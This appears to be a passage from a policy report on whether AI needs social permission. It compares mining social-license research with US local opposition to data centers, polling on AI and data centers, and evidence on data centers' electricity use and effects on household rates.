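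Benefits still raised acceptance among people who weren't especially trusting. In *Mined the Gaps*, a report on trust and mining, Darby explains that acceptance in the Australian data rose directly with three beliefs: that mining's benefits outweigh its costs, that it contributes to the economy, and that renewable energy needs its minerals. Trust had a bigger effect than either of the last two beliefs. Such direct effects are much less common at individual mines, and Darby concludes that benefits are "rarely the primary driver of trust".

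The belief that the energy transition needs minerals is probably the closest thing in this research to Nadella's claim, because it's about whether society needs what the industry makes. In Australia, people who held this belief were somewhat more accepting of mining. But in a 2025 survey of almost 5,000 Canadians, the public clearly supported mining for critical minerals, and that support didn't help explain whether people trusted or accepted the industry.

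What people ask for can also differ from what makes them trust an industry. Two thirds of Australians in the 2024 survey wanted simpler regulation to speed up the move to renewable energy, but confidence in regulation was one of the main sources of their trust in mining. Darby warns that a government that weakened the rules to build mines faster could lose trust and slow construction instead.

Much of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers, which is one reason for caution. Moffat and others from CSIRO went on to found Voconiq, which ran the 2024 survey. Voconiq sells community surveys to companies, so it gains from the finding that companies need to listen to communities. Most of its models for individual mines are private. Darby has seen dozens of them, but outsiders can't check the claim that benefits matter less at those mines.

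### Is any one thing essential?

Dumbrell and colleagues used published case studies instead of surveys. They gathered 47 from 25 countries, mostly about mining, and looked for patterns in which companies kept or lost their social license. They scored each case at 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1 on ten conditions. For consultation, a company got 0 if all it did was report what the law required or promote the project, and 1 if it shared information openly and acted on feedback.

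They then asked which conditions were necessary (present whenever a company had a license) and which were sufficient (a license followed whenever they were present). None of the ten was necessary. Net economic benefits were not, which contradicts Thomson and Boutilier, and neither was consultation, which counts against the view that listening is the whole answer.

They did find a combination of conditions that reliably went with keeping a license: economic benefits beyond the company, adequate consultation, little media coverage, few protests, and no well-defined and enforced private property rights.

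The last three are awkward. Researchers often treat protests as a sign that a company has no license, so listing the absence of protests as something that preserves a license is nearly circular. And where nobody enforces property rights, people may have no practical way to refuse. Some of the companies that seemed to keep their license may have been operating where the neighbors were powerless. Vanclay argues that protest shows a license is missing, but that a community can stay silent without having granted one.

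The cases are also lopsided, since the license was under threat or already gone in 36 of the 47, and they were all scored by one person. They are decent evidence that there are several routes to acceptance, but a company can't use them to work out how much benefit would make up for a given lack of consultation.

### The critics, and what their opponents say

John Owen and Deanna Kemp, two of the best-known critics of the term "social license", think companies mainly use it to deal with opposition, even though the word "license" suggests that someone granted it. In *Social licence and mining*, Owen and Kemp (2013) reread a landmark 2002 industry report and found that talk of social license was closely tied to the industry's "survival" instincts. They object that a company that sees a community as a risk will do whatever makes the risk go away, which can be quite different from working out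 with people what kind of development they want.

In a later chapter, Owen and Kemp describe how mining companies gradually realized they were unpopular even though demand for their products was consistently strong. This is a problem for Nadella's remedy because strong demand shows that customers find a product useful, and it didn't protect the mines from public anger.

Critics also object that nobody can say who grants the license. It could be the nearest village, everyone downstream, the whole country or an activist group abroad, and they may disagree. In the late 1990s, managers at the Canadian forestry company MacMillan Bloedel looked for a definition, "could not find one" and "made one up". They defined it as meeting social expectations beyond the law. *How Social Licence Came To Dominate The Pipeline Debate In Canada* (The Canadian Press, 2016) reported that politicians, companies and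 environmental groups were all using the term in arguments over pipelines, and that some observers thought it was undermining the legal process. If a regulator approves a pipeline after years of hearings, it isn't obvious why a group that lost should have a veto.

Vanclay replies that social license is a metaphor and was never meant to work like a permit. The metaphor is a reminder to managers that legal approval doesn't settle whether local people accept a project. A company can't award itself the license or assume it has one, and Vanclay thinks nobody should try to measure it, by survey or any other means. Opponents of mining have also used the term against the companies that introduced it, which suggests it is useful for more than corporate public relations.

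This answers the charge of vagueness better than the charge of manipulation. A metaphorical license doesn't need a precise list of who grants it, but a company can still choose which people to count. Vanclay also goes too far on measurement. Surveys can show what tends to accompany acceptance, even though they can't prove that a community has consented. Without them, companies could assume that acceptance depends on whatever they already want to provide.

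### What this predicts for AI

Darby says mining companies usually think of acceptance as a project's benefits minus its harms, multiplied by how much the community knows about it. If people still object, the company tells them more about the benefits. Nadella's plan is better because he wants AI to produce real benefits and accepts that talk won't be enough. But it relies on the same basic reasoning, with widespread use of AI replacing the information campaign. It also mostly leaves out fair procedure and confidence in regulation, which were closely tied to trust in mining.

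The mining research suggests that Nadella is partly right about the country as a whole but mostly wrong about people who live near data centers. Useful AI should make the general public somewhat more willing to accept the industry, particularly if people think the gains are fairly shared. Nearby residents' acceptance should depend more on how the company treats them and how well it limits the harm than on how useful AI is. This may hold for electricity infrastructure as well as mines. When the Queensland power-line company Powerlink surveyed people in areas with new energy projects, the factors behind trust looked very similar to those in mining.

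The way benefits and harms are distributed makes the local problem harder. Darby finds that people generally consider a split fair when those who bear more of the harm get more of the benefit. Better hospitals and schools don't meet that standard, because they help people who live next to a data center no more than anyone else. Suppose that AI from one data center is worth $20 a year to each of 10 million users, and that the site costs each of its 10,000 neighbors $300 a year through things like noise and higher bills. The users gain $200 million and the neighbors lose $3 million, so the project passes a test of usefulness. But a neighbor who also uses the AI is still $280 worse off. Even if the AI were ten times as useful to everyone, that neighbor would be $100 worse off. Paying each neighbor $280 a year would cost $2.8 million, or 1.4% of the users' gains.

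Money alone may not be enough. Darby is wary of leading with payments because they can reduce communities to "economic actors waiting for the right price", and payment cannot make up for some harms, such as the loss of a species.

Most people who use AI don't live near a data center, just as most people who use copper don't live near a copper mine. The comparison with mining is weaker for complaints about lost jobs or unwanted chatbots, which can come from anywhere. The host community for these complaints is more or less the whole country, so the national surveys are the better guide, and those are the surveys in which benefits count for most.

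Mining companies also have to go where the ore is. A developer that one town turns away can often try another, so a single refusal hurts it less, and it has less reason to spend years earning anyone's trust. And the surveys measured what people said they accepted, not what they would vote for or try to block.

Still, the research gives a testable prediction. If data centers are like mines, the towns that turn them away will mainly be those where residents felt that nobody had consulted them or didn't believe that anyone would hold the company to its promises, rather than those where residents have no use for AI.

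## Local opposition to data centers and public opinion of AI

Many American communities are refusing data centers, but few of their residents seem to be giving up AI. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 local data center measures on November 3, 2026, and the side that wanted more restrictions won 40 of them. Meanwhile, about one in four American adults used a chatbot every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

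So people are withdrawing permission for data centers faster than for AI itself. Whether this supports Nadella's warning depends on why they object and whether those who benefit most from AI object less.

### How a community refuses a data center

A developer usually needs a local government's approval to build a data center, often because the land is zoned for farming or housing. A planning commission reviews the request, and then an elected board or council votes on it. If the board refuses, the project can't go ahead on that site, but the developer can look for land elsewhere or go to court. *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports that operators and landowners have been suing after residents won.

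Voters can also take the decision away from the board. In Ohio, several cities and villages put bans in their charters, which work like local constitutions and bind future councils. Such a ban is harder to undo than a zoning vote, but it applies only within that city or village.

A state moratorium temporarily forbids new data centers across an entire state, so a developer has to wait or go to another state. By May 2026, lawmakers in at least 11 states had introduced moratorium bills, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026). Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. According to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, communities then turned to local ballot measures as an alternative.

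The other methods make a project slower or more expensive without forbidding it. A state utility commission sets electricity rates and reviews utilities' plans for new power plants, so it can influence how much power a data center gets and who pays for it. A legislature can repeal a tax break. Texas exempts data centers from sales tax, at a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion, according to figures from the watchdog group Good Jobs First cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Without the exemption, some projects would no longer be worth building in Texas, but a company with enough money could still build them.

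### Three disputes in Wisconsin

In 2025, Microsoft was also refused when it proposed a data center called Project Nova in Caledonia, a village in southeastern Wisconsin. According to Gizmodo, the plan included three data center buildings and a 15-acre electrical substation on 244 acres near an existing power plant. It would have been Microsoft's third data center in the state.

Residents said the project would disrupt their homes and way of life. About 40 people spoke against it during more than two hours of public comment at a September meeting of the village's plan commission, Wisconsin Public Radio reported, and more than 2,000 signed a petition. The commission still approved the rezoning by five votes to two, according to Ground News' *Microsoft Pulls Plug on Plans for 244-Acre Data Center in Caledonia* (2025). Microsoft withdrew on October 8, 2025, before a required vote by the elected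 village board. That vote had been due the following Tuesday, according to FOX6 News' *Data center in Caledonia; Microsoft shuts down plans to build*.

Microsoft withdrew Project Nova, its planned data center in Caledonia, because of "community feedback", even though it had won the commission's vote and no law stood in the way. This is a fairly clear case of a company losing its social license while its permits were still on track. Such a loss can be limited, however. Microsoft's *Village of Caledonia datacenter project overview* calls the withdrawal a "healthy step" and says the company will work with local leaders to find another site. Nadella gave his warning at Davos about three months after the withdrawal. As far as the reporting shows, though, Caledonia's residents were objecting to a building, and a more useful Copilot would probably not have changed their minds.

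The city of Port Washington had a similar argument that autumn, but with a different result. Krawczyk (2026) explains in *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* that strong local opposition didn't keep the data center out, and that voters responded in 2026 by requiring voter approval for tax incentives, which makes it harder to build the next one. A developer who doesn't need the incentives can presumably still build.

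Residents of Janesville organized against a proposed data center even though the town looked like a much easier place to build one. The city owns the empty site, where General Motors ran an assembly plant from 1919 to 2008. Building there would take no farmland, and the town had already lost its biggest factory. According to Ballotpedia (2026), a developer called Viridian Partners proposed an 800-megawatt campus with 11 buildings, at an estimated cost of $8 billion, and the city council was considering it in February 2026. The residents' group, No Janesville Data Center, proposed requiring voter approval for any project costing more than $450 million, and the measure passed in November.

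The Janesville vote means the developer has to persuade the town's voters as well as its council, but it doesn't ban the campus. The mining research suggests that people care a lot about having a say, which is what voters demanded in both Port Washington and Janesville. The Ohio towns that banned data centers outright fit this finding less well, because a ban leaves no project to consult residents about.

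### How much has opposition stopped?

Most news reports take their figures from Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the company 10a Labs. It adds up the value of projects blocked or delayed amid local opposition and counts the groups organizing against them. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered two years and found 142 groups in 24 states. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) found at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, blocked or delayed in three months, with opposition groups active in 49 states. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833.

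The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) puts the 2025 total at $156 billion. The quarter therefore reached about 83% of that total, more than three times the 2025 quarterly average. By that figure, several outlets were wrong to write that the quarter had matched all of 2025.

The dollar totals overstate what opponents have stopped, because they count a delayed project at its full value, the same as a blocked one. In the first report, $46 billion of the $64 billion was delayed and $18 billion, or 28%, was blocked. The causes of delay are also hard to separate. Clark and Halsey think aging power grids and slow grid connections are a far greater risk to the build-out than opposition, and a project waiting for both a permit and a power line could reasonably be counted under either cause.

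The number of groups may be the better sign of how local opposition will develop. It more than doubled in one quarter, and a group that has won in one town can help opponents in the next.

### The elections of 2025 and 2026

Georgia elects the five members of its utility commission, which Republicans had controlled for about thirty years. Democrats won two seats in special elections in November 2025, when the effect of data centers on power bills was a major issue. Ruddock reports that they won a third in November 2026, which gave them control of the commission. These elections may matter more than most of the local votes because a utility commission's decisions apply to every data center its utilities serve.

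Of the 41 local measures in November 2026, 21 were in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Ruddock counts 13 states with data centers on the ballot, while most reports say 10. Voters in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. The data center proposed in Janesville was 32 times that limit. Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned data centers outright. A co-founder of Conserve Ohio, the campaign behind ten of the charter amendments, told Ruddock that several passed with more than 70% of the vote.

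Harwood, North Dakota, was the exception. Its voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centers.

Opponents of data centers won 40 of the 41 votes, but the places that voted aren't a fair sample of American towns. Opponents organize where they are angry, and a town that is content with its data center has little reason to hold a vote. Some of the measures were also only advisory. But a few measures in Illinois, Nevada and New Jersey asked voters to allow or endorse data centers, and those lost too. Ballotpedia found in August that all four measures decided earlier in the year had also gone against data centers.

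The victories in races for state and national office are weaker evidence. Ruddock cautions that such victories rarely hinge on one issue, and that voters were also worried about prices and corruption. Sherrod Brown made data centers central to a winning Senate campaign in Ohio, and Abdul El-Sayed did the same in Michigan, where he tied them to the cost of living. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, and Hannah Pingree, who won in Maine, both want to pause construction statewide. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa had urged the outgoing governor to impose a moratorium until the legislature could act. At most, these results show that opposing data centers didn't hurt these candidates. Leading the Future, a pro-AI political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions together with affiliated groups, with little apparent effect.

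Matthew Rodriguez, a Texas organizer, said residents of rural counties were angry because the people closing schools for lack of money were also "giving billions to data centers". This complaint is about fairness and would be just as strong if AI were extremely useful.

### What Americans think of AI in general

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research center run by The Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. The poll asked 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026, whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. Sixty-four percent said too fast and 8% said too slowly. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

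Democrats were more worried than Republicans (76% to 54%), but the parties agreed on much of what government should do. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation. Nadella's September condition, that AI must help people and stay under human control, is therefore close to what the public says it wants. Almost four in ten trusted neither party to handle AI well.

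Pew had already found this opinion in February, when 63% of respondents said AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). The two polls offered slightly different answers, but there is no sign of a big change.

Views of data centers became more negative over the same months. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, compares a Pew survey from January with one of 10,548 respondents from July 20 to August 9. The share calling data centers mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54%, for home energy costs from 38% to 50%, and for the quality of life of people nearby from 30% to 49%. Only 4% thought data centers were mostly good in each of these areas. Worry about the pace of AI hardly changed, so the data centers themselves, or the news about them, must explain much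 of the shift.

### What they think of a data center nearby

In a November 2025 Harvard survey of 1,000 people, about 40% supported a local data center and about 32% opposed one, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). No major poll in the spring or summer of 2026 found a similar result.

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports a March survey in which 71% of adults were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant when Gallup asked about one with the same wording. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked more than 3,200 adults how they would feel about a new data center "in your local area to support artificial intelligence". *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), from ITIF, a technology think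 tank that wants more data centers built, ranked them last among ten kinds of local development, well behind power plants. TechRadar (2026) covers another poll of registered voters, conducted for the energy data service Heatmap Pro. The most recent poll is Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*.

| Poll | When | Asked about | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | November 2025 | A data center | About 40% | About 32% |
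| Gallup | March 2026 | Data centers for AI | About 25% | 71% |
| University of Virginia | Published June 2026 | A new data center to support AI | Under 20% | 65% to 66% |
| ITIF | August 2026 | A new data center | 26% | 46% |
| Heatmap Pro | August 2026 | A facility near their community | Not reported | 75% |
| Rasmussen Reports | Published November 2026 | A data center | Not reported | 57% |

Question wording probably explains much of the range in opposition, from 46% to 75% within a single month. More than a quarter of ITIF's respondents neither supported nor opposed a data center, so its question evidently made it easier for people without a firm view to stay neutral. Mentioning AI in the question also seems to lower support.

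That makes it risky to infer a trend from polls by different firms. Comparing Heatmap's polls with each other is safer. An earlier Heatmap poll, cited in *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025), found 44% in favor and 42% opposed. By August 2026, opposition was 75%, and strong support had fallen from 13% to 4% in a year.

Opposition is also unusually widespread. Gallup found a majority opposed in every major demographic group, with no meaningful difference by age, race, education, income or whether people lived in a city. Groups differed mostly in how strongly they were opposed, with 56% of Democrats strongly opposed, compared with 39% of Republicans. So more or less every group is withdrawing social permission, at least when people imagine a data center in their own area.

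Support for data centers depends heavily on where people imagine them being built. America Is All In (2026), a climate advocacy coalition, found that support exceeded opposition by nine points when its question wasn't about people's own communities, but opposition exceeded support by nine points when it was. By late August, however, many people had turned against data centers anywhere. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) reported that 51% thought new data centers were bad for the country and 20% thought they were good.

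### Do people who use AI support it more?

Public opinion of AI worsened as more people used it, which suggests that usefulness does not earn permission in any simple way. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that between April and November 2025 the share of adults using AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21%, while the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. The next spring, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that use had increased but opinion had worsened, with more people seeing harm than good in AI's effect on their daily lives.

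Older Americans use chatbots less than younger ones but have a less negative opinion of them, according to Pew data reported in Techyes' *Pew research ai chatbot usage advancing too quickly* (2026). In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI than people over 60. ITIF found that the youngest adults opposed data centers for training AI models by 38% to 31% but supported ones for online banking.

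These two patterns show that wider use of AI does not guarantee higher approval. Neither proves that using AI makes people dislike it, or even that it fails to make them like it. Young people have more reason to worry about entry-level jobs, and within each age group, the heaviest users could still be the most supportive. Support might also have fallen further if nobody had found AI helpful.

Nadella could reasonably reply that people can use AI without getting much from it. Only 30% of Americans told Pew that AI makes them more productive. If most users get only small conveniences, his condition hasn't been met, and falling support is what he warned of. But this reply doesn't support his remedy of telling firms and workers to use AI more. If daily use can rise by half in seven months without improving AI's reputation, that remedy won't be enough, and the benefits will have to be much larger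 or more visible.

Some people who find AI useful also want it regulated. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told The Associated Press that she regularly uses AI to create assignments and help with tests. She also wants it regulated, mainly to protect children.

### What opponents object to

Hardly any opponents of data centers say AI is useless. When Gallup asked opponents in April to explain their views in their own words, half mentioned the resources that data centers consume, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% energy. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, such as traffic or better uses for the land, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the rest had concerns about AI itself.

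Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) gave 1,000 adults a list instead, in May, and asked what they would think about if a company proposed a data center in their community. They could choose as many items as they liked:

- higher energy or water prices: 58.8%
- environmental harm: 50.4%
- people losing their jobs to AI or automation: 43.7%
- AI making society worse: 36.5%
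- more local jobs: 27.1%
- more local tax revenue: 26.7%
- AI making society better: 13.6%

The last figure bears most directly on Nadella's argument. He wants people to associate data centers with better hospitals and schools, but about one in seven thinks of benefits like these, while more than twice as many think of AI making society worse.

Still, a person who complains about bills may also be judging how useful AI is. People might accept paying $10 more a month if they thought AI was curing diseases. Nadella originally argued that energy is too scarce to waste, and half the opponents in Gallup's survey cite the use of resources. We can't tell from the lists of reasons how many of them would relent if the resources went to something they valued.

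Electricity bills may also matter less than people say. The Harvard survey asked respondents how a facility would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life, and whether they would support it. Support was more closely tied to expectations about quality of life than to expectations about prices, the Salata Institute at Harvard reports. Gallup found a similar pattern. Among people who worried about the environment, 78% opposed a local data center, compared with 52% of those who didn't. Worry about the cost and supply of energy made much less difference, with 73% of those who worried opposed and 65% of those who didn't. One possible explanation is that supporters and opponents alike expect higher bills, so that expectation doesn't predict which side someone takes. Another is that people find it easier to tell a pollster their bill will go up than to say they don't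 want the place where they live to change.

### What would change their minds?

ITIF's poll comes closest to testing usefulness. ITIF asked whether America should build more data centers and varied what they were for. People favored data centers for online banking, video streaming and photo storage by 42% to 24%, but opposed ones for training AI models by 33% to 31%. (ITIF describes the 42% as majority support, but it is a plurality.) The buildings would be much the same, so the 20-point shift in net support must come from what people think of the purpose.

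This result supports Nadella's warning, because people do seem more willing to accept a data center when it does something they already rely on. But they may be rating AI lower because they think it's dangerous or will take their jobs, not because they think it's useless. An AI that automated half the country's office work would be very useful by Nadella's business standard, and it could well reduce support for AI data centers further. ITIF also asked about data centers in the country as a whole, where support is higher to begin with, and didn't ask whether people would accept a banking data center near their home.

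RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% would support a data center in their area. Support fell to 23% if the data center would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. Since the first $5 reduced support by 14 points and the next $45 by only 11 more, many people appear to object to paying anything at all for someone else's data center.

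The University of Virginia asked people who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would win them over. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% would accept only a payment above $1 million. Paying $10,000 to everyone in a median-sized county would cost about $240 million. That would win over only about half of the non-supporters, bringing total support to just under 60%. A developer may be able to afford this, since $240 million is 3% of the expected cost of the Janesville campus (though Janesville has more people than the median county). But the answers are hypothetical, and the question described a negotiation, in which people have good reason to start high.

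Appeals to the national interest have much less effect. *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, a German survey experiment, reminded some respondents of "digital sovereignty", the idea that a country should control its own computing. This raised support for more data centers only marginally. The study also showed people hypothetical projects whose features varied at random, a conjoint design that lets researchers estimate the effect of each feature separately. Support varied substantially with these features. Germans evidently cared more about the terms of a particular project than about a general reason for building data centers. Similarly, the literature review in *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) describes public opinion as conditional acceptance rather than simple rejection.

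The Rainey Center, an American advocacy group, found that telling voters that modern data centers recycle water improved net support by 31 points. This is the largest effect in any of these polls, and it suggests that some opposition rests on things companies could fix or explain. The effect would probably be smaller in a real dispute, where opponents could respond. In January, Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* (2026) found that people who had heard a lot about data centers were more negative than those who had heard a little. Sixty-seven percent of the first group thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of the second. People who already dislike data centers may read more about them, but these figures give little reason to think that opponents just need more facts.

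The Rainey Center's respondents also wanted promises they could enforce. Two thirds supported making operators sign agreements on community benefits before construction starts, and only 15% thought a voluntary commitment was enough. The mining surveys similarly found that confidence in regulation was among the main sources of trust.

### Can the industry carry on without permission?

Local opposition and negative public opinion may not matter very much. Caltech researchers point out that more Americans are becoming regular users, that data center vacancies are at an all-time low, and that Anthropic is paying $15 billion a year to use data centers owned by SpaceX. Companies that meet resistance are moving to new markets, such as Utah, which approved an enormous project. On this view, the public never formally gives or withdraws permission, and people keep using AI even as they complain to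 pollsters and block some data centers.

People can use AI while opposing data centers, just as demand for metal stayed strong however unpopular the mines were. This is rational for each person, because an opponent in Ohio who stops using a chatbot loses a handy tool and no data center closes. Continued use is therefore weak evidence that people consent to the data centers. In NORC's surveys, daily use of AI at work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025, and some of those people presumably use it because an employer told them to.

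But the argument depends on companies always being able to build somewhere else. So far they have been able to, because most refusals have been local, and a company that leaves Caledonia can try the next village. This gets harder as the number of opposition groups grows, and a statewide moratorium would rule out every village in the state. Maine's outgoing governor vetoed one, but her successor has called for a pause.

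## Who pays for AI's electricity, and what Microsoft promised

Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 1.7% of the world's total. (A terawatt-hour is a billion of the kilowatt-hours on a household bill.) Spencer and Singh (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a report for the International Energy Agency (IEA), projected 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, around 3% of the total. By November the agency was projecting roughly 1,000, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

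The three percent figure covers the whole world, and some places will get far more of the growth than others. The IEA expects data centers to account for almost half of the growth in US electricity demand to 2030.

Nadella's June 2025 estimate of 2% to 3% of US electricity use, which he said might double, was too low. Microsoft has since cited an IEA estimate that US data centers use 200 terawatt-hours a year. That is nearly 5% of the roughly 4,100 terawatt-hours the country uses, so their share was already close to his doubled figure. The IEA expects their use to more than triple, to 640 terawatt-hours, by 2035.

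### Energy per question

A single chatbot answer uses very little electricity. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* that a typical query to a large model takes 0.31 watt-hours, with the middle half of queries between 0.16 and 0.60. They all work at Microsoft. The company cites the version published in the journal *Joule* in 2026 and compares the energy to running a microwave oven for two seconds or less.

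The researchers divided a server's power by the number of tokens it produces per second. Suppose a server with eight AI chips draws 7 kilowatts, and cooling and other overheads bring that to 8.4. If it produces 2,300 tokens a second across all users, a 300-token answer accounts for 0.13 seconds of server time and about 0.3 watt-hours. The researchers repeated this kind of calculation for 10,000 random combinations of answer length, power and overhead. Earlier estimates were 4 to 20 times higher, mainly because they did not account for a busy server handling many requests at once.

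The estimate is credible for short text answers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, and Google measured 0.24 for a typical request to its Gemini app. These companies all have an interest in a low number, but outside measurements of open-weight models are mostly consistent with the study.

When a model reasons at length or works as an agent, producing around 5,000 tokens, the median electricity use per query rises to 3.91 watt-hours. Oviedo and colleagues calculated that a billion short queries a day would use 0.7 gigawatt-hours. If a tenth of the queries are long, the total rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours, and that tenth uses more than 60% of the electricity. The efficiency improvements they expect soon would bring the total down to 0.8 gigawatt-hours, still slightly more than the 0.7 for short queries alone without those improvements.

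A billion short queries a day use only about 0.26 terawatt-hours a year, or a twentieth of 1% of what data centers used in 2025. Nobody needs to feel guilty about asking a chatbot a question, but this figure is a poor measure of the load on the grid. It leaves out model training, and Spencer and Singh report that generating video, reasoning and running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per task as simple text. Data centers also do a lot of work unrelated to AI.

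### How a data center changes other people's bills

A utility has to recover the cost of its power plants, lines and fuel from its customers. Much of that cost stays nearly the same however much electricity people use. Spencer and Singh put the capital costs of plants and networks at around 40% to 60% of the total. A big new customer helps pay these costs but may also create new ones.

Suppose a utility recovers $1,000 million a year by selling 10 terawatt-hours, which works out to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then adds 2 terawatt-hours, and everyone pays the same rate. What happens to that rate depends on the cost of serving the data center:

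| Added cost per year | Total cost | Rate for everyone | Yearly bill at 10,000 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | $1,150 million | About 9.6 cents | $958 |
| $200 million | $1,200 million | 10 cents | $1,000 |
| $300 million | $1,300 million | About 10.8 cents | $1,083 |

The utility breaks even at $200 million because that is 10 cents for each new kilowatt-hour, the same as the old average. A data center lowers the rate if it costs less than the average to serve, and raises the rate if it costs more.

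A data center is likely to be cheap to serve where the grid has spare capacity. Its average demand is typically 75% to 90% of its peak, so it steadily uses equipment that would otherwise sit idle at night. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* compares this to an airline that can lower fares on a route with many reliable passengers.

Where capacity is tight, the utility has to build new plants and run its most expensive ones more often. A company can build a data center in one to two years, but a major power line usually takes much longer. Operators also tend to reserve more grid capacity than they use at first, because they install their computers gradually, and the utility may build for demand that never arrives.

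A data center that "pays its own way" protects other customers from a rate increase but doesn't lower their rates. In the expensive case, regulators could charge the data center the full $300 million, or 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and everyone else would stay at 10 cents instead of paying 10.8. In the cheap case, if the data center pays only its own $150 million, everyone else also stays at 10 cents and misses out on the lower rate.

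Working out which costs belong to the data center is also harder than it sounds. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the surrounding region, holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in a future year. All buyers pay the same price. Suppose existing customers need 100,000 megawatts at $50,000 each, for a total of $5 billion. New data centers then need another 5,000 megawatts, which raises the price to $80,000. Existing customers now pay $8 billion for the same capacity. The data centers' bills include the $400 million for their own share, but not the extra $3 billion paid by everyone else.

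### What studies of electricity rates found

Growing demand seems to have held US electricity rates down until about 2024. Researchers at the consulting firm Brattle and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research center, compared states between 2019 and 2024. According to the American Public Power Association, inflation-adjusted prices fell in the states where demand grew most and generally rose where it shrank. The biggest causes of rising rates were the costs of poles, wires and other equipment and of protecting them from disasters, according to Marginal Revolution's *Are new data centers boosting electricity prices?* (2025).

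An average price can fall without helping any household. If the data center in the example above bought its 2 terawatt-hours at 7 cents, the average would drop to 9.5 cents while every household still paid 10. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group are careful about this in slides summarizing their work, saying that where business demand grew, business prices fell and residential customers "were not harmed".

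A second problem is that data centers may choose places where power is already cheap. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten et al., 2026) uses instrumental variables to try to rule this out. This method needs a factor that affects where data centers go but doesn't affect electricity prices in any other way. If prices still move with that factor, the data centers are probably the cause. The paper estimates that a doubling of data center capacity lowered residential prices by roughly 4% over 2015 to 2024, according to a summary from EPRI, a research institute funded largely by utilities.

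Georgia Tech researchers looked at counties instead and found that rates rose slightly on average after the first data center arrived, according to *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) by E3, an energy consulting firm. E3 thinks the question needs more research before anyone applies that result to today's large clusters.

The studies disagree less than they seem to. A state's average electricity price can fall while rates rise in one county, and most of the good data ends in 2024, before electricity supply became so tight in some regions. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a literature review from Columbia University, finds that average prices largely kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024 and then rose faster in 2025. It attributes this to a range of regional causes, not to growing demand alone.

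Data centers have pushed prices up most clearly in the PJM region. E3 reports that a 2026 update from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found the same general pattern as before, except in PJM. Prices in PJM's auctions reached the legal maximum in successive rounds, and the market's independent monitor named expected demand from data centers as a key reason. Spencer and Singh point out that there were others. New power plants were waiting a long time for grid connections, and PJM had introduced new auction rules before fully testing them. The demand forecasts may also count some projects more than once, since developers often apply for power at several sites and build on one.

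Texas also has many data centers on the way, but on March 5, 2026, electricity prices for future delivery there were fairly flat to 2030. Traders evidently expected new solar, wind and batteries to keep up with demand, although they may have doubted that developers would build everything they had announced.

Half of Americans told Pew that data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs. They were probably wrong about most of the country up to 2024, but their view is much more reasonable in Virginia now. It could also become true elsewhere, since Watten et al. caution that limits on supply could reverse the effect they found.

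Companies with a stake in the answer pay for some of this research. E3's *The Load Factor Effect* (2026) discloses that CloudHQ, a data center developer, hired E3 to estimate what rates in Virginia would have been without data centers. This is a reason to check the assumptions, but the finding about the years before 2025 doesn't depend on industry-funded research, because the government laboratory found much the same thing.

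### Microsoft's five promises

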